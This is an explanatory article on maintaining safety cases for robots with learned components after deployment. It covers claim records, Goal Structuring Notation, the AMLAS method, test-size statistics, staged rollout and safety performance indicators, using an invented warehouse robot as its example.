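# Keeping a learned robot's safety case valid after deployment: monitoring, diagnosis, restriction, update and revalidation

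## What one-off certification covers and what changes after deployment

Robots that share space with people, such as warehouse carts, delivery vehicles and robotaxis, now learn part of their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Before such a robot goes to work, someone has to judge it safe enough. That judgement usually covers one version of the robot, in one kind of place, on one date. After deployment, the developer updates the software, the surroundings change, and daily use reveals faults that testing missed. To keep the approval valid, engineers trace each change or incident to the parts of the original safety argument it affects, and redo the work those parts need.

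### Basic terms

A *learned component* is a part of the robot whose behaviour comes from training on data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses a typical example, a neural network that finds traffic cones in images so that a car can recognise a construction site on a highway. Training set the network's internal numbers, without an engineer writing down what a cone looks like. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the network will respond to a cone lying on its side at dusk.

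A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It contains *claims*, which are statements that can be true or false, such as that the cone detector performs well enough. The *evidence* for this claim is a test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66 per cent. The *argument* is the reasoning from this figure, and from others about the training data, to the conclusion that the component is safe enough for its job. An *assumption* is a condition that a claim depends on but does not prove, such as that the test images resemble the construction sites the car will encounter.

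The claim depends heavily on that assumption. Herd and Heinemann convert the test counts into a degree of belief in the claim, leaving an uncertainty of 2 / (2,334 + 106 + 2), or about 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. This tiny figure reflects only the sample size. They then add more uncertainty manually, because a large count doesn't prove that the dataset was good.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the approval allows the system to operate, such as places, speeds and weather. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes one for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. The aircraft taxis at 25 knots in low visibility, on a wet runway, at dusk, with no crosswind. A safety argument built for those conditions does not support taxiing at noon in strong wind.

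### What one-off certification does well

In one-off certification, an authority or an independent assessor judges a fixed design against requirements at one date, and the approval holds while the design and its use stay the same. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before they can get this approval. In aviation, the requirement is often a number. In Denney and Pai's example, the aircraft may leave the side of the runway (a lateral overrun) at most once per million taxi operations. The developer has to show that the safeguards, including a runtime monitor, a backup controller and emergency braking, reduce the risk enough to meet this target.

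One-off certification produces a clear decision with a date and a version number. The developer cannot redefine success afterwards because the requirement was set first.

Someone from outside the project also examines the system as a whole, which matters more for learned robots than for most machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that perception tests, proofs about simplified models and runtime monitors are each useful, but none of them by itself shows that the complete system is safe. For example, if a detector misses a pedestrian, a planner that works correctly will still plan as if the street were empty.

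A stricter defence of the one-off approach holds that if operation forces a change to the safety argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises this as the traditional view. It has some merit, because a promise to monitor and repair is a poor excuse for a weak initial argument. Denney and Pai want safety cases to change over time, but they still insist that each one cover the worst credible outcome.

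### How its premises fail

The approval depends on the robot's design and use staying the same. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli lists what a safety argument typically rests on, including the design, the configuration, the environment, the list of hazards, the risk estimates and the effectiveness of the safeguards. Habli adds, "All of the above can, and often, change". Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect autonomous systems to change more in operation than other systems do.

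The most visible change is a software update. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on bringing DevOps, the practice of developing, releasing and monitoring software in one continuous cycle, to automated driving. Developers are under pressure to adopt it because AI is advancing quickly and they are expected to respond fast to incidents. But the faster a developer repairs a fault, the sooner the existing safety evidence describes an outdated version of the system. Retraining makes this problem worse than an ordinary bug fix does, because new training data can change how the network responds to scenes that the old version handled well. The figure of 95.66 per cent for one network therefore does not carry over to its successor.

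The environment can also drift while the robot stays the same. For example, road crews may switch to a different cone, or a warehouse may replace its lamps. Herd and Heinemann say that shifts in the data and new technology around the system can invalidate a safety argument. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, uses the term "closed-world assumptions" for the premise that the world will keep resembling the training data, which open-world use often breaks. Unlike an update, drift has no author or release date from which a review can start.

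The way people use the robot can also drift. Denney and Pai call this *practical drift* and describe how it could happen on the runway. In good weather, the operator lets the aircraft stray a little further from the centreline, or lets the perception system disengage later, to free the runway sooner. Nothing bad happens, so the looser limits come to seem normal, and the operator may relax them again. Each step breaks a claim in the approved safety case, but the lack of accidents makes the rise in risk hard to notice. Denney and Pai compare this to drivers keeping up with traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but generally carries a higher risk.

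Finally, operation reveals situations that were absent from the tests. Denney and colleagues demonstrate this with the runway follower, which had been trained in clear and overcast weather. It followed the centreline until it reached a runway intersection where the painted line stops. The scenario also included shadows and an obscured line, and the network veered off the centreline. These conditions are ordinary at an airfield. Nothing had changed since approval, so the safety argument already had a gap when it was approved, as the strict view holds. But test data are finite, and some gaps show up only in use. Habli adds that accidents are rarely total surprises. The information usually exists beforehand, but it is hard to find or analyse, or people give it low priority.

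### The assurance loop

The alternative is to treat approval as the start of a repeated cycle, the *assurance loop*. It has six steps:

1. **Validate.** The developer gathers evidence for every claim in the safety case, and an assessor accepts or rejects the result.
2. **Deploy.** The operator puts that exact version to work inside its operational design domain.
3. **Monitor.** The operator tracks measured quantities tied to the claims and assumptions (safety performance indicators), each with a threshold.
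4. **Diagnose.** After a breach or an incident, engineers work out which claim or assumption it contradicts.
5. **Restrict or update.** The operator limits where, when or how the robot runs while the claim is in doubt, and the developer changes the system if a limit is not enough.
6. **Revalidate.** Engineers identify the claims that the change or incident may have made invalid (for a change, by change impact analysis), renew the evidence for those claims, and return the robot to service.

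The loop still needs a full assessment at the start. That assessment produces a *baseline*, a fixed version of the system and its safety case. Engineers compare every later change with this baseline.

| | One-off certification | Assurance loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | One fixed design for a stated use | A baseline, plus a procedure for changing it |
| What triggers new work | A change to the design or its use that the approval does not cover | Any update, incident, breached threshold or change of surroundings that touches a claim |
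| How long evidence stays valid | As long as design and use stay the same | Until a change or an observation puts its claim in doubt |
| Who decides | An authority or assessor, at one date | The authority for the baseline; safety staff at the developer and operator for changes within the procedure, as far as the law allows |
| What it costs | A large assessment before deployment, and another for each major change | The same first assessment, then monitoring, records and staff for as long as the robot runs, with less retesting per change |

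Whether the loop is cheaper depends on how well engineers can tell which claims a change affects. If every update affects every claim, the developer pays for a full assessment each time as well as for the monitoring. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature survey by Cârlan and colleagues, which found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone. The survey also found that impact analyses are too pessimistic, so engineers redo work that the change did not affect. Zheng and colleagues list "modular re-assurance", which means checking an updated component without reassessing the rest of the system, among the problems that still need stronger theory.

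*Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019) argues that static safety methods force developers to make worst-case assumptions so strict that they cannot build autonomous systems at a reasonable cost.

### Where the idea came from

Safety engineers expect a safety case to be maintained after approval. The UK Ministry of Defence policy *Safety Cases* (ASEMS, 2023) requires project teams to maintain "through-life safety cases". In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Ewen Denney called it unfair to criticise safety cases as something people get approved and "then forget about", though he conceded that the safety case has traditionally been "a static thing".

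*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which predates the work on dynamic safety cases, quotes a standard under which operators should check any change to a system's deployment against the assumptions in its safety case. According to the paper, such standards offer little advice on how to do this. One change forces others, in a "ripple effect", and engineers struggle to find them all when the documents are badly structured.

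*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed connecting the safety case to the running system. Habli's slides on the paper set out a cycle of four steps. Engineers identify the uncertainties in the safety argument and tie each one to something measurable. They then monitor those quantities, analyse how the readings affect confidence in the claims, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both. Rules could automate part of the response. One rule deletes branches of the argument that relied on an assumed traffic density if traffic grows denser than that. Another gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. Denney and Pai later wrote that the 2015 work was the first to suggest this link from monitoring to changes in the argument. The paper was a four-page sketch, and Habli's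 slides leave basic questions open, such as how to choose which uncertainties to monitor.

Work on keeping a safety case valid after deployment goes by several names, including continuous assurance and "continuous recertification" (*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026). ENTRUST, a method for software that reconfigures itself, automatically produces a new version of the safety case with each reconfiguration (*Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems*, 2019). *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2019) proposes using machine learning to supply evidence as a system's behaviour evolves. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) proposes that when a monitor detects exposure to an unknown hazard, the robot should react at once while its developers begin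 a slower redesign.

Denney and colleagues (2023) gave a simple rule for revising a risk estimate between missions. Suppose a hazardous event occurred in 10 of 1,000 simulated runs, so the safety case puts its probability at 1 in 100. Over the next 200 missions, it should occur about twice. If it occurs five times, engineers pool the counts to get 15 in 1,200, which raises the estimate to 1 in 80. They then recalculate the risk of an accident and stop operation if it exceeds the approved target. Herd and Heinemann do something similar for confidence in a claim, but deliberately make confidence grow slowly while the detector performs well and drop at once when it does not. Most runtime monitors are cruder. *CUBICS* (2026) describes their typical output as a verdict on whether the system has violated a constraint, with no probability of failure.

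"Dynamic" approaches to safety also differ on whether a robot should trade safety against performance while it runs. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* would let the robot assess its own safety and adjust its performance during operation. Denney and Pai distrust such designs because these trades can start practical drift. They would keep the approved level of risk fixed and measure departures from it. The assurance loop follows their approach by judging every change against a baseline.

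Abeywickrama and colleagues come closest to describing the full loop. Their framework covers design, operation and the period after an update. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, ranked by cost and importance to safety. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. So far they have built only the design phase, and they leave learned components to future work. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce" ten years after the original proposal.

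## Recording what each safety claim rests on before deployment

Engineers can trace a change to the claims it affects only if someone has written down what each claim depends on. A *claim record* links one claim to its assumptions, evidence, software version, tests and monitors. The developer writes it before deployment, while the people who ran the tests still remember the test conditions.

### A warehouse robot and its claims

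Consider an invented robot that fetches goods in a warehouse, in aisles where people also work. It drives at up to 1.5 m/s and picks items from the shelves with an arm. Its safety case contains three claims:

- C1: A safety laser scanner stops the robot before it touches a person. This assumes a dry floor and a load of at most 50 kg.
- C2: A learned camera detector slows the robot to 0.3 m/s when a person is within 4 m, and misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. This assumes lit aisles and clothing like that in the tests.
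- C3: The arm stays within its permitted reach. A conventional limiter enforces this around a learned picking policy, which is a neural network that chooses the arm's movements.

C1 involves no learning. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance from the speed, the load and the grip of the floor, then measure it. C3 involves a learned policy, but the limiter checks every command and blocks any that would take the arm too far. The evidence for C3 therefore concerns the limiter and stays valid when the developer retrains the policy, provided the limiter and the arm stay the same. C2 is the most difficult claim because it depends on how a neural network responds to images of people.

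C2 is also acceptable only because of C1. If the warehouse has 50 robots and each meets people 200 times a day, there are 10,000 encounters a day, and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10 misses. Each time, the robot carries on at full speed and the scanner has to stop it. If the floor gets wet, those 10 misses become much more dangerous, although the camera has not changed. The record therefore needs to link claims to each other as well as to their evidence.

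### The record for C2

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector slows the robot to 0.3 m/s when a person is within 4 m, and misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Definitions | An encounter starts when a person comes within 4 m in the camera's view, and ends once the person has been away for 10 seconds. A miss is an encounter in which the detector sends no slow-down command in the first 0.5 seconds |
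| Hazard | The robot approaches a person too fast |
| Related claim | C1, because the scanner has to stop the robot after a miss |
| Assumptions | A1: the aisle lighting is at least 100 lux at floor level. A2: workers wear the kinds of clothing on the test list |
| Evidence | E1: 3,000 encounters in the warehouse without a miss, with 140 workers over six weeks. E2: 600 staged encounters without a miss, 400 of them with kneeling workers. E3: braking tests in which the robot reached 0.3 m/s within 1.5 seconds of every command |
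| Version | Detector 1.0, with the fingerprint of its file; robot software 1.0; camera type and mounting height |
| Tests to repeat | T1: replay of the images from E1. T2: the staged encounters. T3: the braking tests |
| Monitors | M1: a light sensor on the robot, for A1. M2: a monthly check of work clothing, for A2. M3: a log of moments when the scanner tracks someone within 4 m and the camera detector reports nobody, for the miss rate |
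| Open doubts | E1 contains only 41 encounters with kneeling workers |
| Owner | The safety engineer who approves changes to this record |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. A different file gives a different code, so the fingerprint identifies the detector more reliably than a version number typed by hand. The operator still has to set the monitors' thresholds on field data for the monitoring step.

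The miss rate has no meaning without these definitions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a simulated car. The safety case allows a miss rate of up to 7 per cent within 50 m, and requires that, in 99 per cent of sequences of five images, the detector misses pedestrians within 80 m in no more than one image. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a detector with a 7 per cent miss rate would break the five-image rule in about 4 per cent of sequences, four times what the rule allows. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next. C2 counts encounters because what matters is whether the warehouse robot slows down for the person.

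The field for open doubts comes from Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. They recommend listing *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not hold. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, while others, such as thin test coverage, only weaken the support for it. The 41 kneeling workers are a defeater of the second kind, and the developer addresses it with the staged encounters in E2.

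The developer can also turn an assumption into a claim with its own evidence. For A1, the operator would measure the light in every aisle and file the results.

### Drawing the links

*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements:

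| Element | Shape | Example from C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | "The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters" |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Argument over detection, then braking |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report on the 3,000 encounters |
| Context | Rounded box | Definition of an encounter |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | "The aisle lighting is at least 100 lux" |
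| Justification | Oval marked J | Why testers count encounters instead of images |

An arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head runs from a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications.

The strategy splits C2 into two smaller claims. C2.1 is that the detector sends the command in time, and its evidence is E1 and E2. C2.2 is that the robot slows down once it gets the command, and its evidence is E3. If both are true, C2 is true.

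Under the standard, an assumption covers the entire argument below the point where the developer attaches it. If the developer attaches the lighting assumption to C2, it also covers the braking tests. A lamp failure would then require the developer to recheck the braking evidence, even though the brakes work just as well in the dark. Attaching the assumption to C2.1 avoids this. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

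One element can also support several claims. C1 and C2 might both use measurements from the same braking test. If the developer fits different brake pads, an engineer can start at the test report and follow the arrows backwards to both claims. The main reason to draw the links before anything changes is to make this search possible.

Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, as the working group points out. A circle labelled "encounter test report" also looks the same whether the report is about last week's detector or last year's, so the claim record has to include the detector's version.

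### Arguing for a learned component

The diagram for C2 does not show what evidence a learned detector needs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from York. It has six stages, each with a GSN template that the developer fills in. The paper's example is a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

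Stage 1 sets the scope, starting from the whole vehicle. The developer decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divides that by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance. The result is the permitted chance of missing one sign. The warehouse developer can do the same calculation. If 10 misses are tolerable in a day with 10,000 encounters, the permitted chance of a miss is 1 in 1,000 per encounter.

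In stage 2, the developer turns this into requirements that a neural network can meet or fail. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors in position. They also require the developer to show that a network with this score meets the original safety requirements. That step deserves suspicion, because the combined score can stay the same while misses rise and false alarms fall. Stage 2 also requires the network to keep its score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. For C2, the equivalent ranges would cover light, clothing and posture.

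Stage 3 requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developer has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Images from another warehouse, with different vests, would raise the same problem for C2. The developer then builds separate data sets for training, for choosing between trained networks, and for final verification. The team that trains the network must not use the verification set.

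Stage 4 is training, which usually produces several acceptable networks. The developer then has to choose between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Borg and colleagues had to build this trade-off into the formula they used to pick their network, and they advise the whole team to agree on the trade-off first.

Stage 5 tests the chosen network on the verification data. Paterson and colleagues want this data to be deliberately difficult, for example a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Mathematical proofs can sometimes supplement the tests by showing that small changes to an image won't change the output, but they don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

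In stage 6, the developer installs the network in the robot, logs every assumption about the hardware, software libraries and expected inputs, and tests the network again on the robot. Paterson and colleagues apply this stage to later updates as well as the first deployment.

SMIRK is a useful check on AMLAS because its developers, Borg and colleagues, did not invent the method. They believe they were the first outsiders to apply it comprehensively. AMLAS prescribes 34 items of documentation and data, and the safety case was large even though they deliberately chose a narrow operational design domain. Their work shows that outsiders can follow the method from start to finish, but it is weak evidence that the method makes robots safer, because SMIRK exists only in a simulator and its developers insist that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Paterson and colleagues also list basic questions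 that remain open, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements.

### How many encounters C2 needs

AMLAS leaves the size of the test to the developer. For C2, a short calculation gives the minimum.

Let *p* be the true chance that the detector misses a person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

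(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. With *n* = 3,000, the exact limit is 0.000998, just below 1 in 1,000. The smallest sufficient test is 2,995 encounters, so E1 supports C2 with a margin of only five encounters.

A detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that C2 has a 95 per cent probability of being true, because that probability also depends on what the developer knew about the detector beforehand.

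With one miss, the upper limit rises to about 4.74 / *n*, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 encounters. To support C2 despite that miss, the developer would have needed to plan a test of about 4,740 encounters. A detector that meets C2 can also fail this test. One that misses 1 person in 2,000, half the rate C2 allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. For one that misses 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent.

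This tempts developers to retrain and retest until a detector passes. If ten different detectors each miss exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The record should therefore list the failed attempts too.

Encounters are *independent* if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Images from the same video are far from independent. At 10 images a second, a person who stays in view for five seconds supplies 50 images, so 60 people would be enough to fill a test of 3,000 images. Repeated encounters with the same worker are closer to independent, but they still share a jacket, a height and a way of walking. The warehouse developer counts at most one encounter per worker per shift.

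Even that may not be enough, because in the worst case whether the detector sees someone depends entirely on who the person is. The 3,000 encounters would then amount to only 140 trials, one per worker, and the upper limit on the share of workers missed would be about 2 per cent. E1 therefore does not rule out that the detector would consistently miss 1 in 50 new workers. Testing with more people helps more than repeating encounters with the same ones.

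*Representativeness* means that the test has the same mix of situations as the work. Kneeling workers made up 41 of the 3,000 encounters. None of the 41 was missed, so the upper limit on the miss rate for kneeling workers is about 7 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, kneeling workers at their usual share of encounters would account for about 1 miss per 1,000 encounters, which is the whole allowance. During a stocktake, when they might make up 5 per cent of encounters, they would account for 3.5 misses per 1,000 and C2 would be false.

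The 400 staged encounters bring the limit for kneeling workers down to about 0.7 per cent, if staged kneeling looks like real kneeling. But the developer cannot add E2 to E1 and claim 3,600 representative encounters. Verification data that over-represent hard cases, as AMLAS recommends, help to find weaknesses but give poor estimates of how often those weaknesses matter, so C2 needs both kinds of test.

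### Keeping the links machine-readable

A well-kept document could be enough for a warehouse robot with three claims, but larger systems are hard to manage this way. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) cites a 200-page preliminary safety case for surveillance on airport surfaces. It also reports that industry typically writes safety cases as free text, which software cannot easily check for consistency.

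In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) propose building the whole engineering process around a machine-readable safety case. Their tool, ACME, stores the type and location of the file behind each piece of evidence, along with a small program that checks it. When someone changes the file, the next evaluation reruns the check and marks any evidence that no longer passes.

The paper's example is an underwater vehicle. One check reads a spreadsheet that lists the failure rate, per billion hours, of each electronic part in a proximity sensor's power supply. It divides the rate of failures that no safeguard catches by the total failure rate of safety-related parts, then subtracts the result from 1. The answer must exceed 0.9. For the parts in the paper, it is 1 − 8.5/129, or 0.93. If an engineer removed the error correction from the microcontroller's memory, the rate of uncaught failures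 would rise from 8.5 to 107.5 and the answer would drop to 0.17. The tool would then mark the evidence as failed, even if the engineer had not thought of the safety case.

For C2, a similar check could compare the detector's fingerprint in the test report with the one on the robot, then confirm that the report contains at least 2,995 encounters and no misses. No such program can determine whether the test clothing resembles what people wear in the aisles. Someone also has to review the checks themselves. For example, according to the paper's text, one of its printed checks should examine parts t4, t5 and t6 of the control model, but the code fetches t4, t6 and t7.

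ACME appears to save a lot of time. Three engineers each developed the same two subsystems using a different method. The one who worked with documents alone took 505 and 1,143 minutes, the one with general modelling tools took 262 and 502, and the one with ACME took 87 and 105. The first engineer's times would be longer if they included the last two steps, which cover evaluation during operation. But with only one engineer per method, the results may partly reflect differences between the engineers, and the comparison did not assess the quality of the safety cases. ACME handled the project's largest real set of models, with 5,689 elements, in 4.1 seconds.

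*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) also addresses this problem by encoding version 3 of GSN as an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can process.

### Deploying in stages

Some of the evidence for C2 can come only from the warehouse itself. The developer therefore deploys the robot in four stages, each with a condition for moving on:

| Stage | What happens | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|
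| Running without control | A trained driver steers three robots at normal speed. The detector only logs the commands it would have sent | 3,000 counted encounters without a miss, and a check of A1 and A2 in every aisle |
| Supervised | The detector controls the speed, and a person walks beside each robot with a stop button | 500 encounters in which the robot slowed after every command; stopping tests for C1 passed with a 50 kg load; reach tests for C3 passed; no unexplained use of the stop button |
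| Small fleet | Five robots work unsupervised in one zone | At most 12 misses in 20,000 encounters, no contact with a person, and a successful trial of every monitor |
| Full fleet | All 50 robots work throughout the warehouse | No planned end; the operator returns to an earlier stage or restricts the robots if field data put a claim in doubt |

The first stage produces E1. Reviewers have to find the encounters using the scanner's tracks and the ceiling video, because the detector doesn't log people it misses. The driver keeps to normal speed because driving slower would give sharper images than the detector will get later.

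The developer learns little from a robot under a driver's control about how people will respond when it slows down by itself. Workers may learn that it gives way and start stepping in front of it, which would change the mix of encounters. The developer can first observe this behaviour in the supervised stage, while someone can still intervene.

A rule of no misses would be unreasonable for the small fleet. Five robots with 200 encounters a day each reach 20,000 encounters in 20 working days, and a detector that misses 1 in 2,000 would miss about 10 people in that time. The 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is just under 1 in 1,000 with 12 misses and above it with 13. The calculation again assumes independence, so the developer should check whether the misses all involve the same few workers.

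Testing the monitors matters as much as the count. Staff dim the lights in an empty aisle and check whether M1 raises an alarm. If it doesn't, the developer learns that A1 could fail without anyone noticing.

### Two ways the record fails

The first failure is an assumption that nobody wrote down. Suppose the record for C2 left out A2, the assumption about clothing. The test results would look the same. In November, the warehouse manager buys dark winter jackets, and nothing in the record gives the manager a reason to tell the safety engineer. The detector starts missing people, and the engineers look for the cause in the software, which hasn't changed.

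Likewise, any claim that the runway follower of Denney and colleagues steers safely needs the assumption that the centreline is unbroken. The assumption is obvious once someone has seen the aircraft veer off. To find it earlier, reviewers can suppose that all of a claim's listed assumptions are true and look for ways the claim could still be false. Each way they find becomes a new assumption, a new test or an open doubt. This won't catch everything, since reviewers can list only what they think of.

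The second failure is using evidence from a different version of the software. Suppose the developer replaced the detector with version 1.0 after 1,800 encounters in the first stage and used it for the remaining 1,200. Neither version missed anyone. A report without version numbers would show 3,000 encounters and no misses, and C2 would seem to hold. For version 1.0 alone, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/1,200, or 1 in 400.

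The mismatch can also arise without retraining. In the stop-sign example, the developer trains the network with one software library, but the car's small computer needs a lighter one that stores the network's numbers less precisely. Paterson and colleagues warn that this can make the detector worse, so they repeat the verification on the car's hardware. The two files have different fingerprints, even though the training team might reasonably regard them as the same network. A record that includes the fingerprint therefore shows which file the tests covered.

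## Monitoring the claims and assumptions in operation

The record for C2 lists three monitors but gives no thresholds for them. Adding thresholds makes them *safety performance indicators*, so engineers know which claim to reopen when a monitor crosses its threshold.

### Indicators as tests of claims

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use such indicators. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that, under this standard, a system is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable under its own safety case. The developer writes the safety case and so has a lot of freedom to decide what "safe" means, which makes it important to check the claims against what happens in operation.

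*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of an indicator, which consists of a metric, evidence for the metric, and a threshold that bears on a claim in the safety case. The detector's miss rate is an indicator because C2 is false if the detector misses at least 1 in 1,000 people. The number of picks per hour is not an indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

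Ratiu and colleagues say that a breach means the claim is false, but that the absence of a breach does not mean it is true. Treating a breach as proof that the claim is false is too strong for a statistical claim. A detector that misses only 1 person in 2,000 satisfies C2 comfortably, but it would still miss more than 5 people in 5,000 encounters in about one week in 24. A breach of C2's indicator is therefore strong evidence against the claim, but engineers still have to rule out chance.

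*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a draft of UL 4600 also required developers to support perception claims with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. C2 covers only missed objects, so the warehouse developer should also count how often a robot slows down when nobody is there. Staff who lose enough time to these slowdowns may ask for the detector to be made less sensitive.

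The standard distinguishes *lagging* indicators, which record harm or incidents that have already happened, from *leading* indicators, which warn of harm to come. For example, contact with a person is a lagging indicator, while an unexpected activation of a safeguard, such as an emergency stop by the scanner, is a leading one. The standard doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also requires them to store each measurement with the version it came from, so M3's log has to include the detector's fingerprint.

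*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in use and found that their monitoring tools rarely link live signals to development records and to the people responsible.

### Outcomes, assumptions and the learned component

The most direct form of monitoring is to count outcomes, meaning contacts and near misses, which an operator can do without any theory of what might go wrong. But serious outcomes are rare. If a robot touched a person once in a million encounters, five robots that together meet 20,000 people a month would take about four years to record one contact. A year without a contact shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 80,000 encounters. Near misses, such as a scanner stop within half a metre of someone, build up faster, but the cause can't be determined from either count.

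Monitoring assumptions can give a warning before the detector misses anyone. The light sensor M1 checks A1, a scale under the load can check the 50 kg limit in C1, and a moisture sensor can check for a wet floor. If a lamp fails and M1 reads 70 lux, C2 loses part of its support because nobody has tested the detector at that light level, though C2 may still be true. These monitors cover only the assumptions that someone wrote down. For example, M1 raises no alarm in a new room with bright lamps, whatever else is different about the room.

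An operator can also monitor the learned component by checking whether its inputs resemble the training data, or whether its internal activations resemble those that usually precede a failure. These checks can raise an alarm within seconds, even in conditions that nobody listed. But neural networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly and can fail on familiar ones.

### How a miss becomes known

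M3 logs a possible miss when the safety scanner tracks something the size of a person and the detector sends no slow-down command in time. The software saves the images, and a reviewer decides whether the object was a person, because a trolley can produce a similar laser scan.

M3 cannot count anyone whom the scanner also misses. If the scanner sweeps a flat plane just above the floor, it may not detect a worker who is on a ladder or whose legs are behind a pallet. If the camera misses the same worker, the log contains neither a miss nor an encounter. These are also the most dangerous misses, because C1 relies on the same scanner to stop the robot.

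The ten logged misses in 20,000 encounters are half the number C2 allows, but the log includes only misses that the scanner caught. If the scanner caught fewer than half of the detector's misses, the true number would be above 20 and C2 would be false. The operator can look for uncaught misses by reviewing the ceiling video. If the detector and the scanner both missed the same person in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, staff would have to review about 6,000 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Reviewing only encounters with people working on ladders would find such cases sooner, but would not give their overall rate.

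### The cold store

In the small-fleet stage, the five robots meet 20,000 people in a month and M3 logs 10 misses. That rate of 1 in 2,000 is within the claim, and the condition for moving to the full fleet allows up to 12 misses. But during that month, the warehouse opened a cold store inside the robots' zone. Only 500 of the encounters took place there, but they account for 6 of the 10 misses.

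At the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, 500 encounters should produce 0.5 misses on average. For rare, independent events with an average of 0.5, the chance of exactly *k* events is:

P(*k*) = e^(−0.5) × 0.5^*k* / *k*!

The chance of six or more misses is 1 minus the total chance of 0 to 5 misses, which comes to 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000.

This figure slightly overstates the evidence if the engineers picked out the cold store after seeing the data. If they had searched 40 areas of 500 encounters each, the chance of finding six misses in at least one area would be about 1 in 1,750. That is still far too small to blame on luck. The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent, which would be wrong if all six involved the same worker. C2 would still be unsafe to rely on for that worker, and the engineers would look for the cause during diagnosis.

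The fleet-wide indicator raises no alarm because the detector does well outside the cold store, where it missed 4 people in 19,500 encounters, about 1 in 4,900. Even if the cold store became three times as busy, with 1,500 of the 20,000 encounters, the monthly total would rise only to about 22 misses, barely above the 20 that C2 allows. The operator therefore has to split the indicator by operating condition.

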